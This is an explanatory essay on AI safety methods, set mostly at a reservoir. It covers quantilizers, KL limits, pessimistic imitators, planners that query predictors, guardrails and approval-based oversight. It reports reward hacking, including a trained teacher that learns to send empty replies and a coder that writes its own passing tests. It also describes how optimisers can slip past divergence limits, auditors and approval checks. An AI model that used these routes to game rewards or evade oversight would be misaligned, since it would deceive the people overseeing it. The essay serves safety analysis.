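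A quantilizer discards a share 1 − q of the human probability and scales up the rest by 1/q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it is for people. Expected harm therefore can't exceed 1/q times the human level. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the bound as 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. If operators cause a dam failure in one storm in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one in at most 100 storms in a million. Even if the forecasts were so bad that the worst action ranked first, this quantilizer would take it at most 100 times as often as people do.

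At the reservoir, the best tenth of the logged actions contains all the high releases and a seventh of the medium ones. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses a high release half the time and a medium release half the time, which gives a flood risk of 4.5%.

A commenter on *Explained Simply*, an online introduction to quantilizers, thinks the important part of Taylor's work is a proof that they are optimal. If developers know nothing about the true harm except that the human policy keeps it low on average, they can't do better than a quantilizer. Any single action might be the harmful one, so the only protection is to limit how often the policy takes each action to the same multiple of the human rate. A quantilizer is the most valuable policy under that limit because it takes the best actions as often as the limit allows.

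### Rare acts under a KL limit

A limit on KL divergence is a weaker promise, because the divergence is an average over actions. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence of at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Now suppose a system may use any policy within 4.6 nats of the operators. If it raises the probability of a dam failure from ε to p and leaves everything else in proportion, its divergence is

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − ε)].

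With ε at one in a million, the KL divergence stays within 4.6 nats until p reaches 38%, whereas the quantilizer capped p at 0.01%. Even a budget of 1 nat allows p to reach 9.5%. A KL limit does rule out actions that people never take, but it keeps a rare action rare only if the budget is small compared with ln(1/ε), which is 13.8 here.

### What the bound assumes about people

The quantilizer's bound is a multiple of the human level of harm, so developers have to know that level. Ten thousand logged storms without a dam failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of three in ten thousand, which a factor of 100 turns into a bound of 3%. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, where a bad pick is unlikely even if nobody inspects each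 apple. It leaves open how to estimate the expected error and how to choose an acceptable level of risk.

The bound also applies only to single choices. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and the reservoir example shows why. Suppose three high releases in a row would leave the farmers without water. If operators choose independently, they do this once in 8,000 runs of three storms. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 makes the high release every time, so it always causes the shortage. Each high release is only 20 times as likely as before, but three in a row are 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 times as likely. Developers could restore the bound by ranking plans for a whole season, but they would need to know how often people follow each plan, and the logs contain few seasons.

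Finally, dangerous actions have to be rare among the people being imitated. MIRI hoped that a quantilizer wouldn't hand its decisions to a more aggressive optimiser, because delegating like that would be bizarre by human standards. But if the operators routinely left the gates to a piece of software, delegation could easily be in the best tenth of their actions.

### Close to the imitator, far from the person

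Developers never have the human policy itself, so they limit the divergence from a base policy that imitates it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines what such a limit guarantees about divergence from the human policy. Two of the four authors, Cohen and Hutter, had previously argued that an AI that only imitates people is probably safe. Here they study an optimiser whose divergence from the imitation is limited.

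Suppose the dam has an old gate that operators never open, but the imitator assigns a 0.1% probability to opening it in a given storm. Training hardly penalises this error, because it reduces the divergence of the operators from the imitator, which is only 0.001 nats here. A system that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the operators. A system that is certain to open the gate in that storm has a divergence of ln 1000, or 6.9 nats, from the imitator.

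If two towns are each a mile from a third, they are at most two miles apart. KL divergence has no such rule, so two small divergences don't guarantee that the third is small. Imitation training also controls KL divergence in the less useful direction. It penalizes an imitator heavily for missing something people do, but very little for allowing something they never do.

Limiting the total variation distance instead would not necessarily help. This distance is the largest difference in the probability that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues prove that an optimiser under such a limit raises the probability only of value-maximising actions, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the person. At the reservoir, a limit of 10% would let the system move ten percentage points of probability from low releases to the old gate.

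### Why new situations make departures cheap

The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every program that could be producing the human's actions. It gives each program of n bits a prior weight of 2^(−n) and updates the weights on the human's recorded actions. This is Solomonoff induction, which no real computer can carry out exactly.

Write K(x) for the length of the shortest program that computes x. Let U be the value that the optimiser maximises, and let E be an event that happens now for the first time. Then for any value v below the best attainable, some policy achieves more than v, and its total divergence from the imitator ξ, over all its remaining actions, is less than

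d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(history)) bits.

A bit is about 0.69 nats. The constant d covers the code that searches through possible plans, and the last term covers a number that determines when the search stops.

For every program, the proof constructs a double that acts the same way until E happens and then does whatever maximises U. The double needs only Δ extra bits, where Δ is the sum above, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. The two predict identical actions until E happens, so the data up to then don't change the ratio of their weights. When E happens, the doubles hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives any series of optimising actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the optimiser gives it, so the divergence can't exceed Δ bits.

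Switching policy adds this divergence only once, however long the optimiser then acts. If Δ were 30 bits, the divergence would be 20.8 nats. The reservoir system with λ = 10, which best matched informed operators, diverged from the logged operators by 0.23 nats per storm, so it would reach 20.8 nats in about 90 storms. Any lifetime limit that allowed that many storms of sensible behaviour would also allow a permanent switch to a policy that ignores the operators.

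More data hardly helps, because the length of the record doesn't appear in the bound. As the record grows, some of the simple events that could serve as E will have already happened, but there are always others to come, such as the millionth hour of operation. The optimiser can imitate people until one occurs, which uses none of its permitted departure from human behaviour. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

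The theorem shows only that a limit would permit such a policy, and leaves open whether training would find it. The policy is dangerous only on the separate premise that getting nearly the maximum of U is bad. This is plausible when U leaves out something important, as the flood score leaves out August water. The short programs in the proof also need unlimited computation, because they work out their forecasts from scratch. A real imitator that can't read the predictor's forecasts has no equally short description of "do whatever the predictor ranks highest", though it does have short descriptions of cruder behaviour, such as "always open every gate".

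### A teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for this effect in Mixtral-8x7B, a language model that was near the state of the art at the time but is now far behind. They used the base model, which is trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. One copy generated a student's side of a conversation with a teacher. They trained a second network to generate the teacher's side by adjusting Mixtral's probabilities for each token, and rewarded it when a separate model rated the student's reply as positive in tone. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

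A fixed penalty per token didn't work well. The teacher either ignored the penalty after finding a rewarding strategy or never learned anything. The researchers therefore limited the teacher's departure from human behaviour to 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation and built the network so that it couldn't exceed that limit.

With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then tended to do the same, and its empty replies counted as neutral, for a reward of 0.5 each. Empty turns use very few tokens, so a conversation made up of them fits in many of these rewards. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more. It used much of the 20 nats in the first few turns. Further empty turns used little of the limit, because a model gives an empty turn a high probability after several others. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher used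 nearly all of it on the same strategy but couldn't keep its replies empty throughout the conversation.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The first percentage in each cell is for the less optimised teacher.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat teacher | 84.7% to 15.3% | 71.0% to 29.0% |
| Base model and 20-nat teacher | 88.7% to 11.3% | 96.0% to 4.0% |
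| 10-nat and 20-nat teachers | 82.3% to 17.7% | 85.7% to 14.3% |

A behaviour that uses 10 nats of the limit has a probability of roughly 1 in 22,000 under the base model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the teacher's behaviour was further from that of real people than from the base model's imitation of them. They didn't measure this directly.

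When they doubled the conversation to 512 tokens without changing the total budget, empty turns were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. The average divergence per token had halved, but the behaviour was no more human. Developers who monitor only this average could therefore miss a complete change of behaviour.

The experiment supports part of the theory. The optimiser found a simple, unhumanlike behaviour, silence, to which the imitator still gave some probability, and keeping it up added little to the measured departure from human behaviour. But silence is simple whether or not it maximises the reward, so the experiment didn't test the claim that near-optimal policies are simple. The researchers also did only seven training runs, and discarded one because its teacher had learned too little.

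### Later evidence

Nobody seems to have repeated the teacher experiment on a newer model. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a related experiment in which a language model was trained to write code with a grader it could fool. The grader accepted a test function the model had written itself, provided the function ran without an error. Without a KL penalty, the model exploited this 49.8% of the time under one prompt. A stronger penalty reduced the rate to zero, but accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the untrained model's, so most of the benefit of training was lost too.

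In that case, the limit held. The base model rarely produced the exploit, and the penalty was tight enough to outweigh the reward it earned. The loss of accuracy fits the reservoir arithmetic, since useful changes also use up the allowed departure. *GARDO* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in image generators, where KL penalties curb the exploitation of a flawed reward but often slow learning and discourage exploration.

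Drawbacks like these may explain why some developers have dropped the penalty. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all leading language models were trained with one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that recent work sometimes omits the penalty.

Some trained imitators have the opposite fault to the ideal imitator's. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied neural networks that imitated demonstrations of movement and robot-hand tasks. Each network predicted an average action and a spread around it. Away from the demonstrations, where the network had the least data, the predicted spread fell almost to zero.

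For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, the KL divergence is the squared difference in their averages divided by 2σ². Suppose the reservoir reaches a level that no operator has seen, and the imitator predicts a release of 100 cubic metres per second. Raising the average release to 130 gives a divergence of 0.5 nats if σ is 30, but 450 nats if σ is 1. In the second case, the limit keeps the system close to a guess that isn't based on how any operator has acted at that level.

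Rudner and colleagues got better results with a different imitator, a Gaussian process whose uncertainty grows with distance from the demonstrations. That makes learning easier, but the theorem relies on the same uncertainty. In a new situation, a limit based on an overconfident imitator can block a necessary correction, while one based on an uncertain imitator can permit almost any action. No setting of the KL budget solves both problems, because both come from not knowing what the person would do.

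A commenter on the LessWrong page for *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* compared the silent teacher to an adversarial image, which fools a classifier with changes too small for a person to notice. The commenter suggested measuring divergence at several scales. Each empty turn looks normal after the previous one, but a summary of the lesson would show that the teacher never spoke. This method could catch behaviour that looks strange in summary, though the commenter acknowledged that it would need testing.

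### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a repair that gets the missing knowledge by asking the person being imitated. It uses an imitator from an earlier paper, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which keeps a list of plausible models of that person and gives each action the lowest probability that any model on the list assigns it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 100%, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person to choose.

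Suppose two models of the reservoir operators are plausible:

| | Low | Medium | High | Old gate | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 35% | 5% | 0% | – |
| Model B | 30% | 54% | 15% | 1% | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 30% | 35% | 5% | 0% | 30% |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the two models and give the old gate a small probability, which an optimiser could amplify. The pessimistic imitator takes the minimum instead, so it gives the old gate zero probability. The doubles in the theorem's proof fail for the same reason, since they can raise an average but not a minimum.

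The imitator ranks models by posterior weight and keeps a model as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true model, the true model is never dropped, with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, if the true model has a prior weight of one in a million and developers want 99% confidence that it is never dropped, α must be below 10^−8. Developers have to estimate that prior weight, because they don't know which model is true.

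While the true model is on the list, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human does, so a policy's divergence from the human is never larger than its divergence from the imitator. A system within 5 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 5 nats of the operators, which is what developers wanted from the original limit. But the limit is still weak against rare actions. If operators open the old gate once in a million storms, a limit of a few nats may still allow the system to open it often.

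The imitator also asks less often over time. The sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking, over an unlimited future, is finite, so the probability can exceed 10% at only a limited number of steps. The imitator may still never stop asking. A probability of 1/√t at step t would keep this sum finite, yet it would produce about 200 questions in the first 10,000 steps and 2,000 in the first million.

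Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the method in a simulated travel agency with three clients. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of the agent who recommended restaurants. A client would quit if the pattern of recommendations became clearly wrong. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked the agent an average of 487 questions per run, and no client quit. Clients needed a recommendation in only three steps out of eight, so the imitator asked in about 4% of the steps that required a choice. In this example the true model was among the candidates from the start, and the agent always knew the right answer, whereas an operator facing a new kind of flood might not.

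The system also needs something to do when no one answers. Cohen and colleagues let it decline to act, and they suggest assigning zero value to an interrupted history, which encourages it to act when it can. Declining to act isn't necessarily safe at the reservoir, just as withholding an answer isn't necessarily safe.

### Why nobody could build it

The pessimistic imitator needs the weights of a vast number of models, while ordinary training produces a single network. When Cohen and colleagues published their proposal, they couldn't test it because they had no practical way to approximate it. They suggested that an ensemble of networks might be a step towards an approximation. But they were reluctant to recommend an ensemble where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there was a strong argument that it covered all the relevant possibilities.

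Five networks trained on the same logs may make similar mistakes, in which case the lowest of their estimates is also wrong. Language models also give every token some positive probability. If the lowest estimated probability of opening the old gate is one in a million instead of zero, a limit of 13.8 nats allows the policy to open it with certainty.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) keeps the idea of asking for help but drops the KL limit. Its agent maximises expected reward almost all the time. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a large negative reward, −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore has little to gain from a new scheme and much to lose. With L = 100, an agent that expects 0.9 would reject a plan that promises 1.0 if it assigned more than about a 0.1% chance to getting −100 from then on. If the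 best value it expects falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor.

The agent also follows a mentor at random times, less and less often, and eventually performs about as well as its best mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if an event is simple enough and the agent could recognise it by computation, the agent won't trigger it before a mentor has. This covers the kind of simple, unprecedented event that made the KL limit fail. But the guarantee is for avoiding disasters and doesn't keep the agent's routine actions close to human ones. The ideal version of the agent, like the pessimistic imitator, is impossible to compute.

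### Useful acts that no person could perform

If built, the pessimistic imitator would stop the system from opening the old gate, provided people never open it. But it would also stop the system from using a new sequence of gate openings that halved the flood risk without wasting any water. In the online discussion of the proposal, one participant objected that it works only until you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself.

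Someone objected that rewards have limits too, and that if past rewards are a good guide to a new situation, past examples of normal behaviour probably are as well. The reply was that rewards extend further than examples of behaviour, because a person can recognise a won chess game, a safe arrival or a cure for malaria even if they would not have taken some of the steps that led there. This seems right for malaria, where nobody can demonstrate the cure. It is less clear for the reservoir, where a person can see that the town stayed dry in October but may not recognise what the system did to the dam to keep it dry.

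Cohen and colleagues largely accept the objection. They say that their approach cannot reach the best possible performance, only "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance". The experiments with games suggest that useful gains are possible even so, since search made systems much stronger while they still chose among moves that people might play.

But even the divergence from moves like these adds up. Choosing the best of 16 proposals for 40 moves could produce 74 nats of divergence, more than three times as much as the permanent switch when Δ was 30 bits. A limit on total divergence from an ordinary imitator may therefore forbid a long run of good, recognisably human decisions and still permit one simple change to something no person would do. The pessimistic imitator removes much of the risk of permitting such a change, but it doesn't help with the good decisions, because they diverge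 at least as much from an imitator that underestimates how likely people are to make them.

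## Can a series of factual questions turn the predictor into a planner?

A limit on departures from human behaviour only makes sense if there is a human policy to depart from, and a short program can choose actions without one. For every available action a, it asks the predictor for

P(goal | situation, do(a)),

the probability that the goal comes about if the system takes action a. It then takes the action with the highest answer. Every question is factual, and the predictor answers it exactly as it would for a curious engineer. Yet the program as a whole is a planner.

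At the reservoir, three questions per storm are enough. A program whose only goal is to keep the town dry always makes the high release, so a more careful designer would include the farmers in the goal. The August figures in this table are invented, and the last column is calculated as if the two outcomes were independent for any given release.

| Release | Town stays dry | Farmers have enough water in August | Both |
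|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 95% | 76% |
| Medium | 92% | 85% | 78% |
| High | 99% | 40% | 40% |

With this goal, the program always makes the medium release, which informed operators also choose most often. But it uses no information about operators, so the resemblance is a by-product of the goal. If the flood risk of a low release fell from 20% to 17%, that release would score 79% and the program would switch to it in every such storm, while a group of people would probably shift more gradually.

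The goal also has to describe the world itself, not just what sensors show. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) discusses predictors that forecast what cameras and other sensors will show. A program that uses such a predictor to search for the action that makes the most people happy may find one that only makes them look happy on camera. In the reservoir example, if the goal is a dry reading on the town's flood gauge, moving the gauge uphill scores very well. The factual form in the Scientist AI design should let the program query whether the town itself stays dry, provided the predictor has learned to distinguish that from a dry gauge reading.

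### Planning over many days

Planning gets harder when one day's release affects the next. With three choices a day, there are 59,049 possible ten-day schedules and about 200 trillion thirty-day ones. The number grows even faster when schedules can respond to the weather. If the river either rises or doesn't before each new decision, a five-day plan has to specify a release for 31 possible situations. There are about 600 trillion such plans, too many for any program to ask the predictor about each one.

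This isn't much of a safeguard, because standard planning methods need far fewer questions. One method uses only questions about single days. Suppose the program tracks 100 water levels and can choose among three releases. For each level and release, it asks how likely each level is the next day, which takes 30,000 questions. It then uses ordinary arithmetic to find the best release at each level for the last day, then for the day before, and so on, working backwards to the first day. If the river follows the same pattern every day, those answers are enough for a season of any length.

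Another method includes the rest of the season in the question: "What is the probability that the town stays dry and the farmers get their water if we make a high release today and the operators take over tomorrow?" This takes three questions a day. If the forecasts are exact, a program that asks them every morning and picks the release with the highest probability does at least as well as the operators. The operators' chance of success is an average over the releases they might make today, so the best of those releases does at least as well, and the same holds tomorrow. But the operators never actually take over, so the reservoir can drift to levels they have never managed, where the predictor has to guess what they would do.

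### Who decides what to ask

Karnofsky's tool AI does nearly the same calculation as this program, but a person writes the question, reads the scores and can reject the highest-scoring action. When code does those jobs, anyone can still read the goal and the list of actions. Bengio and colleagues rely on this when they require all the scaffold's choices to follow explicit, audited criteria. An auditor of the three-question program can work out in advance everything it might do.

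Auditing is harder when later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose a program is writing to the safety board for permission to raise the water level, and the letter has 20 places where either of two phrasings would fit. The program could find the letter most likely to win approval by asking about all of the roughly one million possible letters. If the phrasings work independently, it needs only 40 questions, because it can settle one place at a time, keeping whichever phrasing scores higher. Each question is about how likely the board is to approve a particular letter, which is reasonable to want to know. An auditor who checked the questions one by one might find nothing wrong, because the manipulation comes from using each answer to write the next question.

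Safety is even harder to ensure when a learned model writes the questions, because no list of possible actions exists beforehand. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's overview of its design by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes a generator that proposes hypotheses and arguments and an estimator that judges them. The generator doesn't have to meet the estimator's safety standard, because it can do only what the estimator approves. This works if the estimator judges all the generator's proposals reliably. But if the generator learns which proposals pass, it may start to produce ones the estimator misjudges.

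### Asking for the plan itself

A program can also leave the search to the predictor. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, a self-described preliminary brainstorming essay from the time of GPT-2, proposes asking for the least improbable scenario in which someone discovers a cure for cancer within ten years. If the answer describes a scientist combining two therapies, people can then combine them. This takes only one question, so the scaffold has no loop to audit.

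According to the essay, such answers should be safe because they describe what ordinary people might plausibly do. The essay acknowledges that a scenario could leave out an important detail, such as the cure starting a plague, and suggests asking follow-up questions about side effects and checking that the scenario isn't outlandishly improbable. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises a different problem. A correct answer to "How can cancer be cured?" is a series of steps, and one of them might be to build an AI agent that cures cancer.

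Even a plan that involves no agent may be a forecast of what an agent would write. A predictor that forecasts documents has to infer who wrote them, and Hubinger and colleagues show that the likely author depends on the quality of the work. An exceptionally strong chess game was most likely played by exceptional humans in 1990, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a machine. The researchers also had GPT-3.5 write an article about the future of AI, which ended by stating that an AI had written it. This is weak evidence that the model inferred an AI author, because later training may have made it more likely to describe itself as an AI.

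Suppose the program queries the predictor for the text of a report, published next year, that explains how to halve the flood risk without losing any water. The predictor assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance to human engineers producing such a report. It also assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance to someone already having an AI capable of writing it and, if that AI exists, a 1 in 2 chance to it publishing the report. Given that the report exists, the probability that an AI wrote it is then 5/6, or 83%. For a report so good that human engineers had only a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of writing it, that probability would be 99.8%.

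If the likely author is an AI with aims of its own, the predicted report may contain whatever that AI would write to manipulate its readers. This can be dangerous even if the predictor isn't superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues compare the predictor to a human researcher who shouldn't be trusted because they are trying their best to write what a malign superintelligence would write.

One remedy they consider is to accept only proofs that a machine can check. This would help in principle, but almost none of the answers people want come in a form anyone knows how to verify. Another is for the program to add conditions that make AI authors less likely, such as a disaster that destroys the chip factories, or even a nuclear war that enough safety researchers survive. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* similarly suggests asking for a discovery by people with no access to AI oracles. But no condition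 on future events can rule out an AI that already exists and can fake the evidence of those events.

The humanlike half of a two-part system has the same weakness if developers build it by asking the predictor what an operator would do. If they ask about an operator whose season went exceptionally well, the answer is more likely to describe one who let software run the gates. Most of the raw data in Carlson's records of elite chess came from bots, which shows that this can happen without anyone intending it.

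Asking whether a given plan would work avoids the question of who wrote it, since the answer depends on the river and the dam. But the program then needs another source of plans, and the predictor has to be right about plans that nobody has tried.

### Bengio's proposed agent

Bengio wants to build an agent in roughly this way. In Bengio's 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin recalled an old criticism of Scientist AI, that anyone could turn it into an agent by asking whether each action would achieve a goal. Bengio confirmed that he plans to do something like that while keeping the predictor's safety. The predictor would estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. For an agent that chooses experiments, the user's goal could be to learn which of two theories is right, and the safety goal could be to harm nobody.

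He said that the same kind of mathematics would apply to this agent, so its probability of achieving a harmful and challenging goal would be exponentially small. A goal is "challenging" here if a network with random weights could achieve it only by incredible luck. He also recognised that a clever policy could defeat an imperfect guardrail by finding harmful actions that it wrongly classifies as safe, much as people find jailbreaks. He proposed that the system estimate how reliable its answers are and reject questions it can't answer reliably. He also proposed training the policy and the guardrail together in one network.

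Bengio and colleagues claim less in their July 2026 paper. Their theorem covers the predictor, and the paper contains no proof for the agent. They leave safety cases for agentic scaffolds to future work, and designing a full agent is beyond the paper's scope. In the paper, the scaffold may search databases or run code, but only to make the current answer more accurate. This scope is consistent with the interview, where Bengio had said that the coming paper would cover the non-agentic version.

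The existing argument doesn't simply carry over, because it assumes that nothing in training searches for dangerous mistakes. A search for the highest answer favours the predictor's mistakes, as it did among the 16 release schedules. Suppose one ten-day schedule in 10,000 would break the dam, but the predictor misjudges it as both safe and very effective. A program that considers three random schedules has a 0.03% chance of considering one of these. A program that considers all 59,049 would find about six on average, and it would probably choose one. This would happen even if training were perfectly consequence-invariant, because the search takes place after training.

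Small risks can also add up over a season. Suppose the guardrail allows any release that raises the log-odds of a dam failure by less than 0.05 (about a 5% increase in the odds). If 100 releases each come just under the limit and their effects add, the log-odds rise by nearly 5, and a background risk of 0.1% becomes about 13%. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk budget among the decisions. Keeping the total increase over 100 releases below 0.5 would mean limiting each release to less than 0.005, and the predictor would have to estimate such small differences accurately.

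### What could the public not ask?

Fornasiere and colleagues propose that public users of Scientist AI be allowed to ask questions only in the factual form, and not about how agents would behave. For example, users couldn't ask what an expert chemist would do in their position to make LSD. Another copy of the system would filter out questions whose answers were likely to cause significant harm. The researchers are optimistic that these measures may be enough for a safe public interface, but they say access would still need regulation.

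The two limits don't stop the reservoir planner, because the question "What is the probability that the town stays dry if we make a high release?" is in the factual form and isn't about an agent. Even the forbidden chemistry question can be put in a permitted form, by asking what reactions produce the substance, so the harm filter would have to catch that version. The filter screens answers for danger, and the flood answers are dangerous only if someone uses them to pursue a bad goal.

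The ban on questions about agents also rules out many useful forecasts. Forecasting elections, wars, strikes and bank runs means forecasting what people will do. The reservoir operators would want to know whether the upstream dam will release water and whether the town will evacuate in time. Fornasiere and colleagues themselves list "Will implementing this policy decrease carbon emissions?" as a useful question, but the answer depends on how companies and drivers respond. A narrower rule might allow questions where human behaviour affects the answer and forbid only questions about the behaviour itself. That would allow the emissions question but not the one about the upstream dam.

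The ban has another drawback for a two-part system. It rules out "What would an operator do with these forecasts?" and "Would Hugh approve of this release?" because both are questions about an agent. A scaffold under this rule couldn't use the predictor to keep the actions humanlike, but could still use it to find the release with the lowest flood risk. Fornasiere and colleagues propose the limits for members of the public, so a developer's own scaffold might be exempt, but then the limits wouldn't restrict its planning either.

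Other limits target the loop more directly. A cap of 20 questions per decision would prevent the search for the most persuasive letter but still allow the three-question program. A ban on questions that depend on earlier answers would also rule out follow-up questions about side effects, which can catch a bad plan. Developers could instead restrict the actions and let the program ask about them freely. If every action comes from a policy that imitates people, the planner can only select among humanlike proposals. But small divergences from human behavior still add up over many steps, and the best plan may be one that no person would propose.

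### Language agents that look ahead

Several research groups have built language agents that forecast the results of their actions. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents (2026)* lists earlier examples, including RAP, a 2023 method that treats a language model's reasoning as planning with an internal model of the world. Most of these systems get their forecasts from a world model, as the SAFARI robot did.

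*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the planner described here. It used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks such as cleaning a plate and putting it in a cabinet. At each step, a small language model proposed four actions, and a world model predicted what would follow each distinct one. A third network, the critic, estimated the agent's probability of completing the task from each predicted situation. The agent then took the action with the highest estimate.

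| How the agent chose each action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| One proposal, carried out directly | 54.4% |
| Majority vote among four proposals | 56.9% |
| Highest estimate, untrained world model | 61.7% |
| Highest estimate, trained world model | 66.4% |
| Highest estimate, true consequences | 70.4% |

The method needs at most 160 forecasts in a 40-step game, because the critic's estimate covers everything after the next step. Forecasting every possible sequence of actions, with four choices at each step, would take about 10^24. The gain of 9.5 percentage points over the majority vote is well outside the margin of error, which is notable because the critic wasn't very good. When Gao and colleagues compared pairs of proposed actions whose success rates differed in trial continuations, the critic ranked only 57% of the pairs correctly. It did much better when the difference was large,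 correctly ranking 11 of the 12 pairs in which one action succeeded in all three continuations and the other in none.

The world model exactly predicted 99.7% of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% of those that revealed new objects. A planner can therefore be useful even when its predictor is far from superhuman.

The policy also kept a gain after Gao and colleagues removed the planner. They had trained it for one pass on the choices that the world model and critic preferred, and its success rate without either rose from 57.1% to 65.3%. Developers who measure a leak by switching off the forecasts should therefore check that the policy has not already been trained on choices made with them.

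Choosing actions by forecasting their results has limits in other settings too. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions? (2026)* examines planners that compare predicted images with a picture of the goal. On three of four simulated tasks, choosing actions by this comparison beat chance, but it often passed over a successful sequence that the search had already found. Planning again after each new observation raised success in a maze task from 77.1% to 91.0%. Some of the success that seems to come from good forecasting may therefore come from correcting bad plans early.

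The results are worse when the agent decides when to ask. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine vision-language models simulate an action before taking it. In the tasks that involved acting, such as navigation and box-pushing puzzles, the simulator was a copy of the real environment, so its forecasts were accurate. Even so, most models outside the GPT-5 family did worse on average with the simulator than without it. Some used it in fewer than 1% of cases, and agents misused about 15% of the simulations. The models are no longer current, and newer ones may do better.

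In Gao's experiment, code queried the predictor about every proposal and always chose the one with the highest score. Qian and colleagues let the agent decide what to ask and how to use the answers, so the predictor served as an adviser. The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that a fixed rule can get more out of mediocre forecasts than an untrained agent gets out of accurate ones.

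Training may close that gap by moving the questions inside the model. *Qwen-AgentWorld (2026)* describes an agent that first learned to predict how its environment would respond, then began to simulate the results of actions in its reasoning before taking them. When a mail server rejected a recipient, for example, it correctly predicted that one configuration change wouldn't help and chose another. Its prediction accuracy on such tasks rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. No scaffold writes the questions here, so an auditor would have to look for them in the model's reasoning, where they may not appear.

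These experiments report success rates, prediction accuracy and how often agents used the simulator, but not whether looking ahead made the agents' actions more or less like a person's. It could easily make them more humanlike at first. For example, few people who had been asked for a clean plate would put it away without washing it, so a forecast that prevents an agent from making that mistake makes it more like a person. In chess, a little search improved the match to human moves, but more search made it worse.

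Researchers could test this fairly easily in a game like ALFWorld. They could record people playing the same tasks, some with the world model's forecasts on screen and some without, and compare the forecasts' effect on people's choices with their effect on the agent's. The agents in these experiments were language models trained to complete tasks, so a full test would also need an agent whose policy was learned from human players.

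## Does requiring human approval stop the leak?

A planner built from factual questions would be less worrying if a person had to agree to its actions first. The most direct way is for the person to approve every action. To save time, a model can predict whether the person would approve. A guardrail relies on predicted harm rather than actual or predicted approval.

All three can fail if the forecasts leave something out. Suppose the reservoir's scaffold sends the operator a short summary that gives the flood risk of each release but doesn't mention August. The approval rates in this table are invented, and the shortage figures follow from the invented August figures used earlier.

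| Release | Flood risk (in the summary) | Risk of August shortage (left out) | Operators who approve from the summary | Operators who approve from both figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 5% | 30% | 45% |
| Medium | 8% | 15% | 70% | 90% |
| High | 1% | 60% | 95% | 20% |

Every figure in the summary is correct, yet 95% of operators approve the high release, which only 20% would accept if they knew its risk of August shortages. A model trained on approvals of such summaries will also favour the high release. A guardrail that counts only floods as harm allows it. If the developers also count August shortages and keep the 10% limit for each harm, the guardrail blocks all three releases, including the medium one that 90% of fully informed operators would accept.

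The omission doesn't have to be intentional. The releases that look best in the summary also harm the farmers most, so a system that searches for the release most likely to be approved will find the one that does the most hidden harm. The same thing can happen whenever a plan gets its visible benefits by sacrificing something the approver doesn't see.

Whether the high release is a leak depends on what "given the same forecasts" means. An operator who had only the summary would approve the release. But the predictor would have given the 60% figure to anyone who asked, so the fairer comparison is with an operator who had that figure. Showing operators every forecast would only partly help, because people often use even good advice badly and a season's plan could involve thousands of forecasts.

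### Predicting what Hugh would approve

Christiano's approval-directed agent, Arthur, takes the action it expects its overseer, Hugh, to rate highest. Because Arthur compares predicted ratings, it has less reason to manipulate Hugh than an agent trained to collect high ratings. Suppose flattery would make Hugh raise all his ratings by 0.2, but in any mood he rates an honest report 0.1 above flattery. Arthur gives the honest report. An agent that maximised the ratings it received would flatter him, since it would gain 0.2 and lose only 0.1.

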